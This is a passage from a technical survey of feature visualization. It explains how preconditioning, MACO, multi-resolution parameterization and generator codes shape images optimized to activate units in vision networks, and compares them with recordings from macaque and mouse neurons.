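The weights do not move the maxima. At a maximum, every gₖ is zero, and if no weight is zero, wₖgₖ is zero exactly when gₖ is. But a deep unit has many local maxima, and changing the direction of steepest ascent can change which one the search reaches.

The weights are essential because without them a Fourier transform only rotates the coordinates, apart from a constant factor, and plain gradient ascent follows the same path as it does with pixels. Zhu and Cangelosi credit the Fourier parameterization with suppressing the noise, but they write their algorithm without weights and with a plain gradient update. The improvement would then have to come from their random shifts, scalings and rotations, or from weights that the written algorithm omits.

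Colors need similar treatment, because the red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together. *Feature Visualization* measures these correlations in the training images and uses them to define three new color coordinates that are uncorrelated. Take just red and green, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Under plain gradient ascent in the new coordinates, the change in the image is the original gradient multiplied by the matrix

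C = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1].

A gradient of (1, 1), which brightens both colors, becomes (1.9, 1.9). A gradient of (1, −1), which makes the image redder and less green, becomes (0.1, −0.1). Brightness therefore changes 19 times as fast as the contrast between red and green. Any soft shading and moderate colors in the finished image may reflect which changes were fast as well as what the unit responds to.

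Olah and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also acts as a regularizer. Ordinary gradient ascent seems to keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, which suggests that it is moving slowly toward the same place. But the preconditioner also seems to reduce high-frequency patterns even with every other regularizer turned off. Both observations are compatible with a search that always stops before reaching a maximum, since stopping early in effect restricts the directions in which the search moves slowly, even though the objective contains no penalty.

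### The 2017 recipe, step by step

*Feature Visualization* combined the preconditioner with random transformations to make most of its images of GoogLeNet. To visualize a channel, the researcher starts from random Fourier coefficients in the uncorrelated color coordinates. Each step turns the coefficients into an ordinary image and then proceeds as follows:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels to avoid artifacts at its edges.
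2. Shift it by a random amount of up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.
7. Run the result through the network, compute the gradient of the channel's average activation with respect to the coefficients, and update them using Adam with a learning rate of 0.05.

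After 2560 steps, the coefficients give the finished image, without any shift or rotation. The random choices allow more than a million combinations, so the image hardly ever enters the network in the same way twice. The results looked much better and developed faster than with ordinary gradient ascent, although Olah and colleagues say that different settings make a fair comparison difficult.

Zhu and Cangelosi used a similar procedure on four classifiers in 2025. For the class "ladybug", all four produced red surfaces with black spots. MobileNet's images contained clusters of repeated ladybugs, ResNet50V2's had sharply separated shapes, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 produced diffuse images without clear boundaries. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute the diffuse images to the way transformers combine information across the whole picture, but the same constraints may work less well on that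 network.

### Why the recipe failed on deeper networks

Fel and colleagues report that deeper networks need more and stronger transformations. The 2017 method needed at least a dozen for VGG, and they found that it failed on modern architectures however many they applied. This fits their measurements of images optimized for a vision transformer, which had excess high frequencies despite the Fourier parameterization.

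The preconditioning formula makes this failure plausible. Small weights slow the growth of fine waves but don't limit it. If a deep network's gradient contains much stronger or more consistent fine waves, they can still dominate the image before the search ends. A larger penalty would require choosing a new λ for each network and would also remove real detail.

### Fixing the strength of every wave

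Fel and colleagues therefore replaced the preference for low frequencies with a strict limit. Their method, MACO (short for magnitude constrained optimization), separates two properties of each wave. The magnitude r is the strength of its contrast, and the phase φ determines where its light and dark bands fall. A Fourier coefficient combines them as z = r·exp(iφ). MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a dataset such as ImageNet and optimizes only the phases:

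maximize over φ: E[f(τ(F⁻¹(r·exp(iφ))))], where r is the average of |F(x)| over the dataset.

F is the Fourier transform, and F⁻¹ turns the coefficients back into an image. The method is based on experiments showing that people recognize objects mainly from phase. Phase sets where each wave changes from dark to light, and an outline appears where many waves change at the same place. An image with the same magnitudes but random phases looks like clouds. Fixing the magnitudes also halves the number of values to optimize and removes the need for λ.

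MACO uses only two random transformations. The first adds noise drawn uniformly from −0.1 to 0.1 to each pixel. The second crops a random part of the image, a quarter of it on average, and enlarges the crop to the network's input size. The search takes 256 steps, a tenth as many as in the 2017 recipe, and uses NAdam, a variant of Adam.

All MACO images made from the same dataset average have the same balance of coarse and fine detail, whatever the unit. An image for a unit that detects clear sky must contain as much fine detail as one for a unit that detects gravel. The overall contrast is also the same, because the sum of squared pixel values depends only on the magnitudes of the waves. Since these magnitudes are fixed, even waves that contribute nothing to the activation have to appear in the picture. The cropping may also encourage repetition, because a random quarter of the image is more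 likely to activate the unit if the pattern appears in many places.

MACO adds a transparency map to fade out unimportant areas. Computing the gradient for the phases already requires the gradient for the pixels, so the method stores the pixel gradients from every step and averages them at the end. Areas with large average values stay opaque, and the others fade out. When an object in a MACO picture stands alone on a blank background, the map has hidden its surroundings, since the image that entered the network had no blank areas.

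Odd colors can also come from the network itself. In a vision transformer, Fel and colleagues found "phantom" objects with arbitrary hues, which they attribute to training on photographs with randomly altered colors. If a network has learned to ignore hue, optimizing an image for it does not favor the correct hue.

### How MACO scored against the older method

Fel and colleagues compared MACO, the 2017 Fourier method, and pixel optimization with the same transformations as the Fourier method, each on 500 ImageNet classes. The plausibility score measures how far an image is from real photographs of its class in the network's internal representation, so lower is better. The transfer score is the percentage of images that other classifiers assign to the intended class, and the table gives its average over six classifiers.

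| Score | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility (lower is better) | MACO | 1473 | 1097 | 1248 |
| | 2017 Fourier method | 1815 | 1817 | 1837 |
| | Pixels | 1866 | 1920 | 1933 |
| Transfer (higher is better) | MACO | 81% | 64% | 91% |
| | 2017 Fourier method | 40% | 40% | 38% |

MACO also had a better Fréchet Inception Distance on all three networks, but by much less. On ResNetV2 it scored 312.7, against 318.2 for the Fourier method.

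The transfer scores are the more convincing evidence. MACO takes its magnitudes from photographs, so some gain in realism is built in, whereas noise that exploits one network's quirks should not transfer to six others. Even so, Fel and colleagues caution that a realistic image does not necessarily explain the network well. An image may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal a feature that the network wrongly relies on, in which case MACO would hide that feature and still score well.

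A later comparison in *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) was less favorable. The paper optimized images for class scores in five networks and checked whether each network assigned them to the intended class. ResNet-50 did so for 29% of the MACO images and 21% of the Fourier images. MACO also did better on three of the other networks, but on DenseNet121 it reached only 9%, against 16% for the Fourier method. The paper also tested whether CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with captions, could recognize the images. CLIP recognized 4% to 18% of the MACO images, depending on the network, and 2% to 10% of the Fourier images, compared with 65% to 71% of real photographs.

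These results are hard to reconcile with a transfer score of 91%. The two groups tested different networks at different resolutions. Görgün and colleagues optimized images of 224 by 224 pixels, while Fel and colleagues used 512 by 512. MACO's cropping may also matter, because the search uses enlarged parts of the image and the test uses the whole. Görgün and colleagues were comparing MACO with their own method, which matches statistics of real reference images, but they still found MACO better than the Fourier method on most measures. Their results suggest that MACO is an improvement, but that how much it helps depends heavily on the network and the settings. They also describe the images from both MACO and the Fourier method as highly repetitive, so holding the spectrum fixed did not get rid of repeated fragments.

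### Building an image at several resolutions

In December 2025, *Back to the Baseline* (2025) still described MACO as probably the latest addition to the methods that use no generative model. But another approach had appeared earlier that year. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, describe an image as a sum of pictures at many resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, and optimize them all at once:

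I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ resize(Pᵣ)), summed over the resolutions r.

Pᵣ is a picture of r by r pixels, and "resize" enlarges it to full size. The tanh function keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, so no penalty on pixel values is needed.

A row of four pixels shows why this helps. Suppose the row is the sum of components with one, two and four pixels, with no tanh. If the gradient is (1, −1, 1, −1), it cancels within each pixel of the two coarser components, so only the finest component changes and the row changes by η(1, −1, 1, −1). If the gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1), the single coarse pixel gets a gradient of 4, each middle pixel gets 2, and each fine pixel gets 1. Every pixel in the row then rises by 7η, so the row brightens evenly seven times as fast as it forms fine stripes.

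This makes the method closely related to preconditioning. The finest component can still represent any image, so the optimizer can still reach noisy solutions, only more slowly. Fort and Whitaker acknowledge that they have no complete theory of why the method avoids noise so well. The spectrum of an image they generated falls with frequency much as it does in photographs, although the method does not impose this pattern.

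They optimized images to match captions such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland", rather than to visualize single hidden units. CLIP turns an image or a caption into a list of 512 numbers, and they adjusted the image until its list pointed in nearly the same direction as the caption's. Each run took 100 steps. At every step they averaged over three versions of CLIP and 32 altered copies of the image, each copy with random noise and a shift of up to 56 pixels. In their example comparison, optimizing the pixels directly gave noise, adding the altered copies and the three models gave some structure, and only the full method gave a coherent picture. They say that one CLIP model is enough, but that some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason.

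Part of the pictures' appearance comes from extra captions. To stop images optimized for CLIP from spelling out the subject in letters, Fort and Whitaker gave the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight. For some images they also gave a positive weight to terms for high-quality computer graphics, such as "volumetric lighting". These additions suit image generation, but they would be misleading in a study of what CLIP responds to, because the negative weight hides the tendency to produce written words, which is a property of the model.

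*Hypersolid* (2026) uses resolutions one after another for feature inversion, which means finding an image that a network represents in the same way as a given photograph. It starts with an image of 28 by 28 pixels and enlarges it in stages to 224 by 224, with 4000 steps at each of five sizes, a total variation penalty and random shifts of up to 32 pixels. The early stages can hold only coarse shapes, so they largely settle the layout before fine detail is possible. In both approaches, a coherent composition may come as much from the coarse components as from the network.

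### How much depends on the settings

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, tested the older constraints one at a time on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images by removing noise from a compressed representation. They optimized that representation instead of pixels. They compared individual channels with sparse autoencoder features from the same layer, and used the first 30 of each to choose the settings.

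Reducing high frequencies in the gradient helped or made no difference in nearly every comparison, and mild random transformations helped both channels and autoencoder features. Channels also benefited from a mild total variation penalty and from blurring the gradient, but autoencoder features in the same layer were so sensitive to smoothing that the final settings left out both constraints.

None of these constraints was sufficient. Every unit the researchers tested gave high-frequency noise unless the search began from an image that the diffusion model had generated while they artificially raised the unit's activation. What a viewer sees may therefore also come from the starting image. For one autoencoder feature, the search gave plain images resembling the starting image at one stage of the denoising process, but a human figure at the other two.

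Szokalski and Modrzejewski chose the settings by eye because the field has no accepted measure of interpretability. For another feature, stronger transformations and a penalty on unusual values turned a muddy texture into a clear cable, which matched the real examples. They suggest that the constraints helped the search escape a poor local maximum. They may well be right, but choosing settings that give clear pictures also favors pictures of familiar things. The match with real examples is better evidence that the cable comes from the feature, and an optimized image alone can't provide that evidence.

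## Why can an optimized input exceed every activation seen on real data?

Constraints can make an optimized image readable, but it usually still activates its unit more strongly than any photograph in the dataset. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) compares the two for the "goldfish" output of CaffeNet. Of 1,431,167 ImageNet photographs, the one that activates this output most shows a goldfish and gives an activation of 40.55. An optimized image gives 72.42, and it was found without gradients. In each round of the search, a generator, which is a network that turns a list of numbers into an image, produced 20 images. A genetic algorithm then kept, mixed and randomly altered the lists whose images scored highest. The search ran for 500 rounds and tried 10,000 images, less than 1/140 of the number of photographs.

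Some of this gap would appear even if the unit computed only a weighted sum of the pixels, because a million images include very few of the possible combinations of 150,000 pixel values. Deep networks add other causes, such as activations with no upper limit and objectives that reward repetition.

### A calculation for the simplest unit

This calculation illustrates the idea with a simplified unit, not a real network. The unit computes f(x) = w·x, where the weight vector w has length 1. Every image in the dataset is white Gaussian noise, meaning its pixel values are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. A 224 by 224 image with three color channels has d = 150,528 such values.

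The activation then also has mean 0 and variance 1, whatever the pattern in w. The chance that one image exceeds a high value t is roughly exp(−t²/2), so among N images about N·exp(−t²/2) exceed it. That number falls to 1 at

t = √(2 ln N).

With N = 1.28 million, about the size of the ImageNet training set, the highest activation in the dataset is about 5.3 standard deviations. A more exact formula gives 4.9, which doesn't change the argument.

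To find the best possible input, we have to fix the length of the image, as Erhan and colleagues did. A noise image has a length close to √d ≈ 388, because its length is the square root of a sum of d squares that average 1. Among all images of that length, x = √d·w has the highest activation, √d ≈ 388. This is 73 times the dataset's maximum, although the image has no more overall contrast than the others.

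Collecting more data barely raises the maximum. Doubling it from 5.3 to 10.6 requires raising N to the fourth power, which is about 2.7 × 10²⁴ images. Reaching 388 would require about exp(d/2) images, a number with more than 32,000 digits. Xiao and Kreiman found similarly slow growth with real photographs: the highest activation in a random sample of ImageNet grew almost logarithmically with sample size. For the goldfish output, the best of 10,000 random photographs reached 30.67. Searching 143 times as many raised the maximum by 32%, compared with the 24% that the formula predicts.

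Now suppose that the images have a hundredth as much variance along w as in other directions. The standard deviation of the activation falls to 0.1, and the dataset's maximum falls tenfold, to 0.53. The optimum is still 388, about 730 times the dataset's maximum, because the optimizer can put the image's whole length along w, however rarely real images point that way. If the images instead had 100 times as much variance along w as in other directions, the ratio would be about 7.

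The gap between the optimized activation and the highest activation on real data depends on how much the dataset varies along the pattern that most activates the unit. In photographs, a wave with 100 cycles across the image has about one ten-thousandth of the variance of a wave with one cycle. A unit may therefore have sizable weights on fine patterns that hardly affect its response to any photograph, but an optimizer can still strengthen those patterns to raise the activation. Optimization thus favors high-frequency artifacts even if the network has no special sensitivity to them.

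### Where real networks depart from the calculation

The optimized image for the goldfish output reached 1.8 times the dataset's maximum, far less than 73 times. One reason is that the network learned its weights from photographs, so its units tend to respond most strongly to patterns that photographs contain. ImageNet has about 1300 photographs of goldfish, whereas a million samples of white noise would contain nothing resembling w. Edges and objects also make very strong responses more common than in Gaussian noise with the same variance.

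Many units respond to only a small part of the image, which narrows the gap further. A first-layer filter 7 pixels wide covers 147 values, so its best patch of typical length reaches √147 ≈ 12. If each of the 1.28 million noise images supplied 10,000 independent patches, the best of them would reach about 6.8, more than half as much.

Xiao and Kreiman tested 100 units in each of four layers of six ImageNet classifiers, as well as units in a network trained on scenes. The optimized images generally activated units more strongly than the best ImageNet photograph did in all but two layers, both early. Those exceptions could be due to small receptive fields or to the image generator, which may be poor at producing the exact fine patterns that early units prefer.

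Pixel values are bounded, so a unit's activation is too, even if the search doesn't fix the image's length as a vector. For a deep unit, the search may stop at a local peak, so the activation of an optimized image is only a lower bound on the unit's maximum activation.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that optimized images activated units in a ResNet-50 much more strongly than natural images did. They used this gap to construct silent units that respond only to optimized images.

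### Unlimited activations, repetition and unusual combinations

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces negative sums with zero but puts no upper limit on positive ones. In a network of ReLU layers without added constants, doubling every pixel's distance from mid-gray doubles every activation. Real networks have added constants, so this is only approximately true of them. Vision transformers also rescale their internal values to a standard spread at each layer, which limits how much contrast alone can raise an activation. A sigmoid, an older type of unit, can't exceed 1, so if a photograph already gives 0.99, an optimized image can raise the activation by at most about 1%.

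The usual objective for a channel increases when a feature repeats across the image. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes this objective as a sum over all rows and columns. Suppose that one clear face activates the face channel discussed earlier at 50 in one of its 169 positions and at zero elsewhere. The average activation is then 50/169, or about 0.3. A photograph of a crowd with 20 such faces averages 5.9, and an image that gave 50 at every position would average 50. Whole faces can't fit at every position because neighboring positions cover overlapping parts of the image, but fragments of faces may fit well enough to raise the average far above that of a crowd. Repetition doesn't have this effect when the objective is the activation of a single neuron. A fair comparison also has to rank the photographs by the same quantity that the search maximizes.

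An optimizer can also combine parts that rarely or never occur together. Suppose a unit's activation rises by 1 for each of ten parts, and each part appears independently in 1% of photographs. Among 1.28 million photographs, two or three will contain four of the parts, and probably none will contain five. The dataset's maximum is therefore about 4, whereas an image with all ten parts reaches 10. Some real parts do occur together, such as a beak and feathers, which raises the dataset's maximum, but others almost never do, such as the cat, fox and car parts that excite the polysemantic unit described earlier. The optimizer can also leave out anything that lowers the activation, whereas a photographer can't easily keep all such objects out of the background.

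But mixing two strong inputs does not always produce a stronger one. Xiao and Kreiman optimized two images for the same unit from different random starts, then used the generator to produce images partway between them. These intermediate images activated the units much more than most ImageNet photographs did. In the last two layers tested, though, the halfway image produced a weaker activation than either original. Some of the patterns that excite a unit may therefore be alternatives that interfere with each other when mixed.

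### The most probable image can be unlike any sample

An optimized image can look unlike every photograph even when it activates the unit no more strongly than photographs do, because in high dimensions the peak of a distribution can be very different from a typical sample.

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But about 1.4 × 10²⁸ different sequences have 60 heads, so 100 tosses will give roughly 60 heads and practically never 100.

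Zhou and colleagues apply the same reasoning to images. In white Gaussian noise, the most probable image is uniform gray, with every value at 0, but samples typically lie at a distance of about √d from it. They prove that a sample falls within half that distance of the gray image with probability at most exp(−9d/64). For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this is less than 10⁻⁹⁰⁰⁰.

They also show that maximizing f(x) − λR(x) finds the peak of a distribution whose density is proportional to exp(f(x) − λR(x)). Even if the regularizer described photographs perfectly, the peak could still be unlike a typical photograph. The linear unit makes the difference easy to calculate. Give its activation a weight β, and use the penalty ‖x‖²/2, which exactly matches white noise. The density is then proportional to

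exp(βw·x − ‖x‖²/2),

which describes white noise shifted by βw. Its peak is the image βw, a clean picture of the unit's filter. A sample from it is βw plus a noise image of length 388. With β = 5.3, the peak and the average sample both have an activation of 5.3, equal to the dataset's maximum in the earlier calculation. But the peak shows only the filter, and in the sample the filter is practically invisible under the noise.

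Stopping the search at a natural level of activation is therefore not enough to produce a typical image. Zhou and colleagues tried something close to this on the vision model DINOv3, adjusting MACO until its images activated each feature about as much as the top four photographs did. The images still often contained high-frequency artifacts. An imprecise optimizer doesn't solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues prove that for Gaussian noise, it misses nearly all typical images unless its errors are about as large as √d.

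The optimized input can still be useful because it leaves out whatever does not affect the unit, but treating it as an example of the unit's normal input would be a mistake.

### How much activation the constraints remove

Fel and colleagues measured how the activation changes when a search has fewer constraints. They optimized class scores in FlexiViT, a vision transformer, and removed parts of MACO one after another. They also removed the random transformations from the older Fourier method. All four versions of MACO kept the fixed wave strengths. Lower values are better for both plausibility and Fréchet Inception Distance, and the plausibility values are comparable only within this table.

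| Method | Class score | Plausibility | Fréchet Inception Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete MACO | 5.12 | 572 | 211 |
| MACO without transparency | 5.05 | 618 | 208 |
| MACO without transparency or crops | 8.18 | 680 | 299 |
| MACO without transparency, crops or noise | 11.7 | 707 | 325 |
| 2017 Fourier method | 3.22 | 673 | 259 |
| Fourier method without transformations | 12.4 | 736 | 313 |

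Removing the random crops and noise more than doubled MACO's score, while the images moved further from real photographs of their classes. MACO fixes the strength of each wave in the image, which sets the overall contrast and the balance of coarse and fine detail, so the higher score must have come from arranging the same waves differently. The Fourier method can also change the strength of each wave, but it scored only 6% higher than MACO when both ran without the crops and noise. In this network, the crops and noise limited the activation much more than the fixed wave strengths did.

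Fel and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between a high score and a plausible image. The trade-off is not strict, because the complete MACO scored higher and produced more plausible images than the Fourier method with its transformations. A badly suited constraint can worsen both score and plausibility. The ablation also does not show what produced the extra activation. An image optimized without crops or noise can rely on exact pixel values and positions, but it can also contain visible detail that the transformations would have blurred or cut off.

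Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, found a similar trade-off when they optimized images for units in convolutional networks using two generators, DeePSim and BigGAN. DeePSim makes texture-like images, usually without whole objects, while BigGAN makes realistic pictures of objects. The Fréchet distance from ImageNet photographs was 197 for DeePSim and 10 for BigGAN. DeePSim reached higher activations in every layer tested, including the final classification layer, with both gradient ascent and evolutionary search. Part of its advantage may be flexibility, since it also reconstructed random photographs much more faithfully than BigGAN.

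### Tests on living neurons

If optimized images exceeded real ones only because of quirks of artificial networks, images optimized for a living neuron should activate it no more strongly than good photographs do. A model of the brain can't test this by itself. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), an optimized stimulus raised a model's predicted response in the human face area to about four times that for a face photograph. But no person saw the stimulus, and the comparison used a single portrait, which probably produces a much weaker response than the best photograph in a large collection would.

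In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo tested optimized images on living neurons in V4, an area in the middle of the macaque visual system. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, they first showed the same images to the animals and to an object-recognition network, and used the responses to match each neuron to a part of the network. They then used the network to create images meant to push a chosen neuron far beyond its usual activity. These images made the neurons about 40% more active on average than natural images did. The network could find stronger stimuli, but it was much less reliable outside the range of images it had learned from, predicting the neurons' responses to the synthetic images with only about 54% accuracy, compared with nearly 90% for natural images.

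Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, controlled the comparison more tightly. They recorded from more than 2000 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of each of five mice while the animals viewed 5000 natural images for half a second each. Overnight they trained a convolutional network to predict the neurons' responses, then used regularized gradient ascent to build an image for each of 150 selected neurons. On later days they showed these images to the same neurons, after setting every image to the same average brightness and contrast so that none could excite a neuron more just by having higher contrast.

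In one mouse, they compared the optimized images with the best matches from 5000 new photographs. They cropped each photograph to the size and position of the optimized image and gave it the same contrast. Of the 150 neurons, 114 responded more to the optimized image, 52 of them by a statistically significant margin, while 11 responded significantly more to the photograph. With the same photographs uncropped, 102 neurons responded more to the optimized image, 62 of them significantly, and 11 again responded significantly more to the photograph.

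The most activating photograph patches closely resembled the optimized images, which often contained corners, curved strokes or checkerboards. So these patterns do occur in natural scenes, but rarely. In the model, only 1.6% of the photographs activated a neuron more than half as strongly as its optimized image did, and only 0.04% more than three quarters as strongly.

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used a neuron's recorded firing to guide the search, so they did not depend on a model's predictions. They recorded from the inferotemporal cortex of six macaques, a late stage of visual processing where many cells respond to faces, bodies or places. Each search began with 40 random gray textures, each shown to the monkey for a tenth of a second. The genetic algorithm kept the ten images that produced the most firing,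 generated 30 new ones from the previous round, and repeated this for up to 250 rounds over one to three hours. The DeePSim generator restricted the search, but not to photographs. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (2021) explains that the generator can combine contours, colors and textures into images that resemble no particular object.

Ponce and colleagues ran 46 such experiments. In 25, the strongest response to a synthetic image differed significantly from the strongest response to a natural one, and in 24 of those the response to the synthetic image was stronger. At one site where photographs did better, the most effective ones showed the animals' daily caretaker in a protective mask and gown. Responses to these photographs exceeded responses to the synthetic images by an average of four spikes per second, or 3.7% of the site's maximum. The synthetic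 images for that site somewhat resembled the same person.

Comparing maximum responses favors the synthetic images, because a search could show up to 10,000 of them, while the natural sets contained 108 or 2550 images. A neuron's response to the same image varies somewhat, so the maximum tends to be higher when there are more measurements. For one neuron, Ponce and colleagues repeated the comparison two days later, showing 2550 natural images and the best synthetic image from each round at least ten times each. The synthetic images from later rounds still produced the stronger responses, so a few unusually high measurements can't explain that result.

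The natural sets in these experiments were also small compared with ImageNet. Going from 5000 to 1.28 million images would raise the expected maximum by about 28% under the formula √(2 ln N). Real neurons do not follow this formula exactly, but the estimate suggests that a much larger collection could match some of the optimized images. The experiments show that optimized images can beat thousands of natural images, but they leave open whether some natural image could do as well.

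In their 2026 experiments, Wang and Ponce ran searches with DeePSim and BigGAN side by side for the same recording site in macaques. They kept 154 paired sessions and counted a search as successful if the firing rate rose significantly above its starting level.

| Area | Successful DeePSim searches | Successful BigGAN searches |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
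| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

BigGAN's starting images made neurons fire more than DeePSim's did in V1, V4 and the inferotemporal cortex. After optimization, DeePSim's images produced more firing in V1 and V4, but the difference in the inferotemporal cortex was not significant. Neurons there could fire at similar rates for a realistic object and an abstract texture. The two generators' optimized images usually looked different overall but shared local details. For one site, DeePSim produced a curved brown surface and BigGAN produced a bird with a similarly curved neck.

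### Artifact or real selectivity?

An extreme activation can be a real property of a unit and still reveal little about how the unit responds to photographs. Suppose that a unit adds the strengths of two patterns with equal weights:

f = (u + v)/√2.

Suppose a unit's activation is u + v, where u and v are the strengths of two patterns in the image. Across photographs, u and v are independent, with variances of 1 and 0.01, so u accounts for 99% of the variation in the activation. But among images of a fixed length, the one that activates the unit most has u = v, so each pattern contributes half of the activation. The top photographs will therefore show mostly u, which usually drives the unit, while the optimized image will show both patterns equally because the unit gives them equal weight. Calling v an artifact makes sense if the question is about photographs, but not if the network may later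 receive inputs with a strong v.

Ponce and colleagues think optimized images probably produce high activations because of what the neurons are really selective for. They suggest that neurons may respond to directions of variation among objects, and that the optimized images lie further along those directions than anything an animal normally encounters. This would explain why an unrealistic image could produce more firing than a realistic one without relying on features unrelated to the neuron's normal selectivity.

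To test whether the synthetic images could help predict responses to natural ones, researchers ranked photographs by how similar their AlexNet representations were to that of a neuron's synthetic image. They then showed the neuron the ten closest photographs, ten from the middle of the ranking and the ten furthest away. The closest produced the most firing, and the rate typically dropped by 5.7 to 21.1 spikes per second, depending on the monkey, with each step from close to middle to far. Similarity to the synthetic image therefore helped predict which photographs would make the neuron fire more, although this doesn't show that every detail in the image matters.

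Ponce and colleagues moved, resized and rotated three synthetic and three natural images and checked whether the images kept the same order when ranked by a neuron's response. The order was more stable for the natural images, so a neuron may tolerate changes to ordinary objects better than its response to an optimized image would suggest.

Wang and Ponce's results also suggest that some of the excess activation in artificial networks does not occur in the later stages of the visual system. Texture-like images produced stronger activation than realistic objects even in the networks' final layer, but they had no clear advantage in the inferotemporal cortex. The comparison is imperfect because recordings are noisy and searches in animals have to be short.

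The experiments on V1 and the inferotemporal cortex constrained the search with either a regularizer or a generator. They support the idea that such a search can find real preferences beyond the range of a natural image set, but they provide little evidence about the noise that optimization without these constraints produces in a deep classifier. For an artificial unit, a researcher can repeat the test of Ponce and colleagues without recordings, by finding the photographs that another network represents most similarly to the optimized image and checking whether they activate the unit more than unrelated photographs do. If they don't, the optimized image is a poor guide to how the unit responds to real data, even if it activates the unit strongly.

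## What changes when the constraint is learned from real images?

Hand-made constraints capture only a few properties of photographs, such as smoothness or the balance of coarse and fine detail. A neural network trained on a large image collection can capture many more, including how the parts of an object fit together. Optimizing images with such a network produces much more recognizable pictures. But like real photographs, these pictures may contain things that don't affect the unit and only tend to appear alongside things that do.

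### Searching a generator's code

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), by Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and others, moved the search from pixels to the code, the list of numbers that a generator turns into an image. The researchers recorded the 4096 activations that each ImageNet photograph produced in a late layer of CaffeNet, then trained the generator to reconstruct the photograph from them. The training also rewarded images that a second network could not distinguish from photographs.

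To visualize a unit with activation f, the search solves

maximize over h: f(G(h)) − λR(h),

where h is the code and G(h) is the image that the generator makes from it. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the unit to the pixels and then through the generator to the code, while the weights of both networks stay fixed. R is a small penalty on the squared size of the code. The method also clips the code's values to keep them in the range that real photographs produce.

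A change to the generator's input code alters many pixels together, which suppresses the noise. The pixel gradient may favor a fine checkerboard, but the search can move toward one only if some change to the code would make the generator produce it. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues say the pictures have more natural colors and more realistic overall structure than those from earlier methods, though they call this a subjective judgment. Their 2016 paper reports that the same generator worked well for networks trained on other datasets and "somewhat well" for other architectures.

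The optimized images have led to findings that researchers could check on real data. In one case, researchers optimized images to make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The resulting images showed branches and trees but no bird. The researchers then edited the bird out of a photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird. This supported what the optimized images had suggested, that the network treats branches as evidence of birds.

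### Did the detail come from the unit or the generator?

Suppose a generator has learned from bird photographs that beaks and feathers go together, so a single number h sets the strength of both. If a unit responds only to beaks, raising h increases its activation, but the optimized image shows feathers as well as a beak. Optimizing the pixels directly would not favor adding feathers, because they don't increase the activation.

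According to Görgün and colleagues, the main drawback of generators is that one cannot tell which parts of the picture to attribute to the network under study. According to the 2019 survey, a powerful generator does increase the risk of misleading pictures, but it can also draw unrealistic images, including blurry and cut-up ones. For example, when the researchers trained CaffeNet on photographs with swapped color channels, the optimized images had the swapped colors too.

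That result shows that the generator does not force everything to look normal, but it doesn't show where a particular detail came from. If a network had learned from birds with blue beaks, the search might well produce a blue beak and still surround it with feathers. A researcher can test whether the feathers affect the activation by painting them out and measuring it again.

The generator in the 2016 paper reconstructs images from the activations of a CaffeNet layer, so two photographs with the same activations in that layer give the same reconstruction. If CaffeNet has discarded a detail by that layer, the search cannot vary it independently. According to the survey, a generator may also be biased toward one target network over others, which makes it harder to compare what different networks have learned.

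The images for a given unit also varied little and resembled the nine photographs that activated it most. A later version of the method therefore added noise at every step:

x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(y|x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(x)/∂x + noise.

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the network assigns to the chosen output y, and p(x) is a learned estimate of how likely the image is. The first gradient raises the output and the second makes the image more realistic. In practice, the search applies the same rule to the code instead of the pixels. It settles on one peak unless noise is added. Noise keeps it moving among images that are realistic and activate the chosen output, so the goal becomes a sample of such images instead of a single best one.

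### Matching the activations of real images

VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, adjusts a new image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of a set of reference images. It uses no generator. For an output class, the references are 50 random training photographs of that class. For an inner unit, they are the 50 patches of training photographs that activate the unit most, each from a different photograph.

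In a channel with four positions, one reference might give activations of 0, 6, 1 and 0, and another 3, 0, 8 and 0. Sorting each list from smallest to largest and averaging the two gives targets of 0, 0, 2 and 7. The image being optimized might have activations of 9, 8, 10 and 7, a typical result when a search repeats a pattern everywhere. VITAL matches the smallest target to the smallest activation, and so on up the list, so the targets for the four positions are 2, 0, 7 and 0. The loss is the average squared difference, here 42.75, and its gradient weakens the pattern at every position, but least at the third.

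Sorting discards positions, so the loss for this channel would be the same if the strong activation were in another corner. Activations in deeper layers depend on how simpler parts fit together, so these layers restrict the layout, but only partly. Görgün and colleagues attribute the unrealistic structure of some images, such as one of a Persian cat, to the loss of local detail in the matching.

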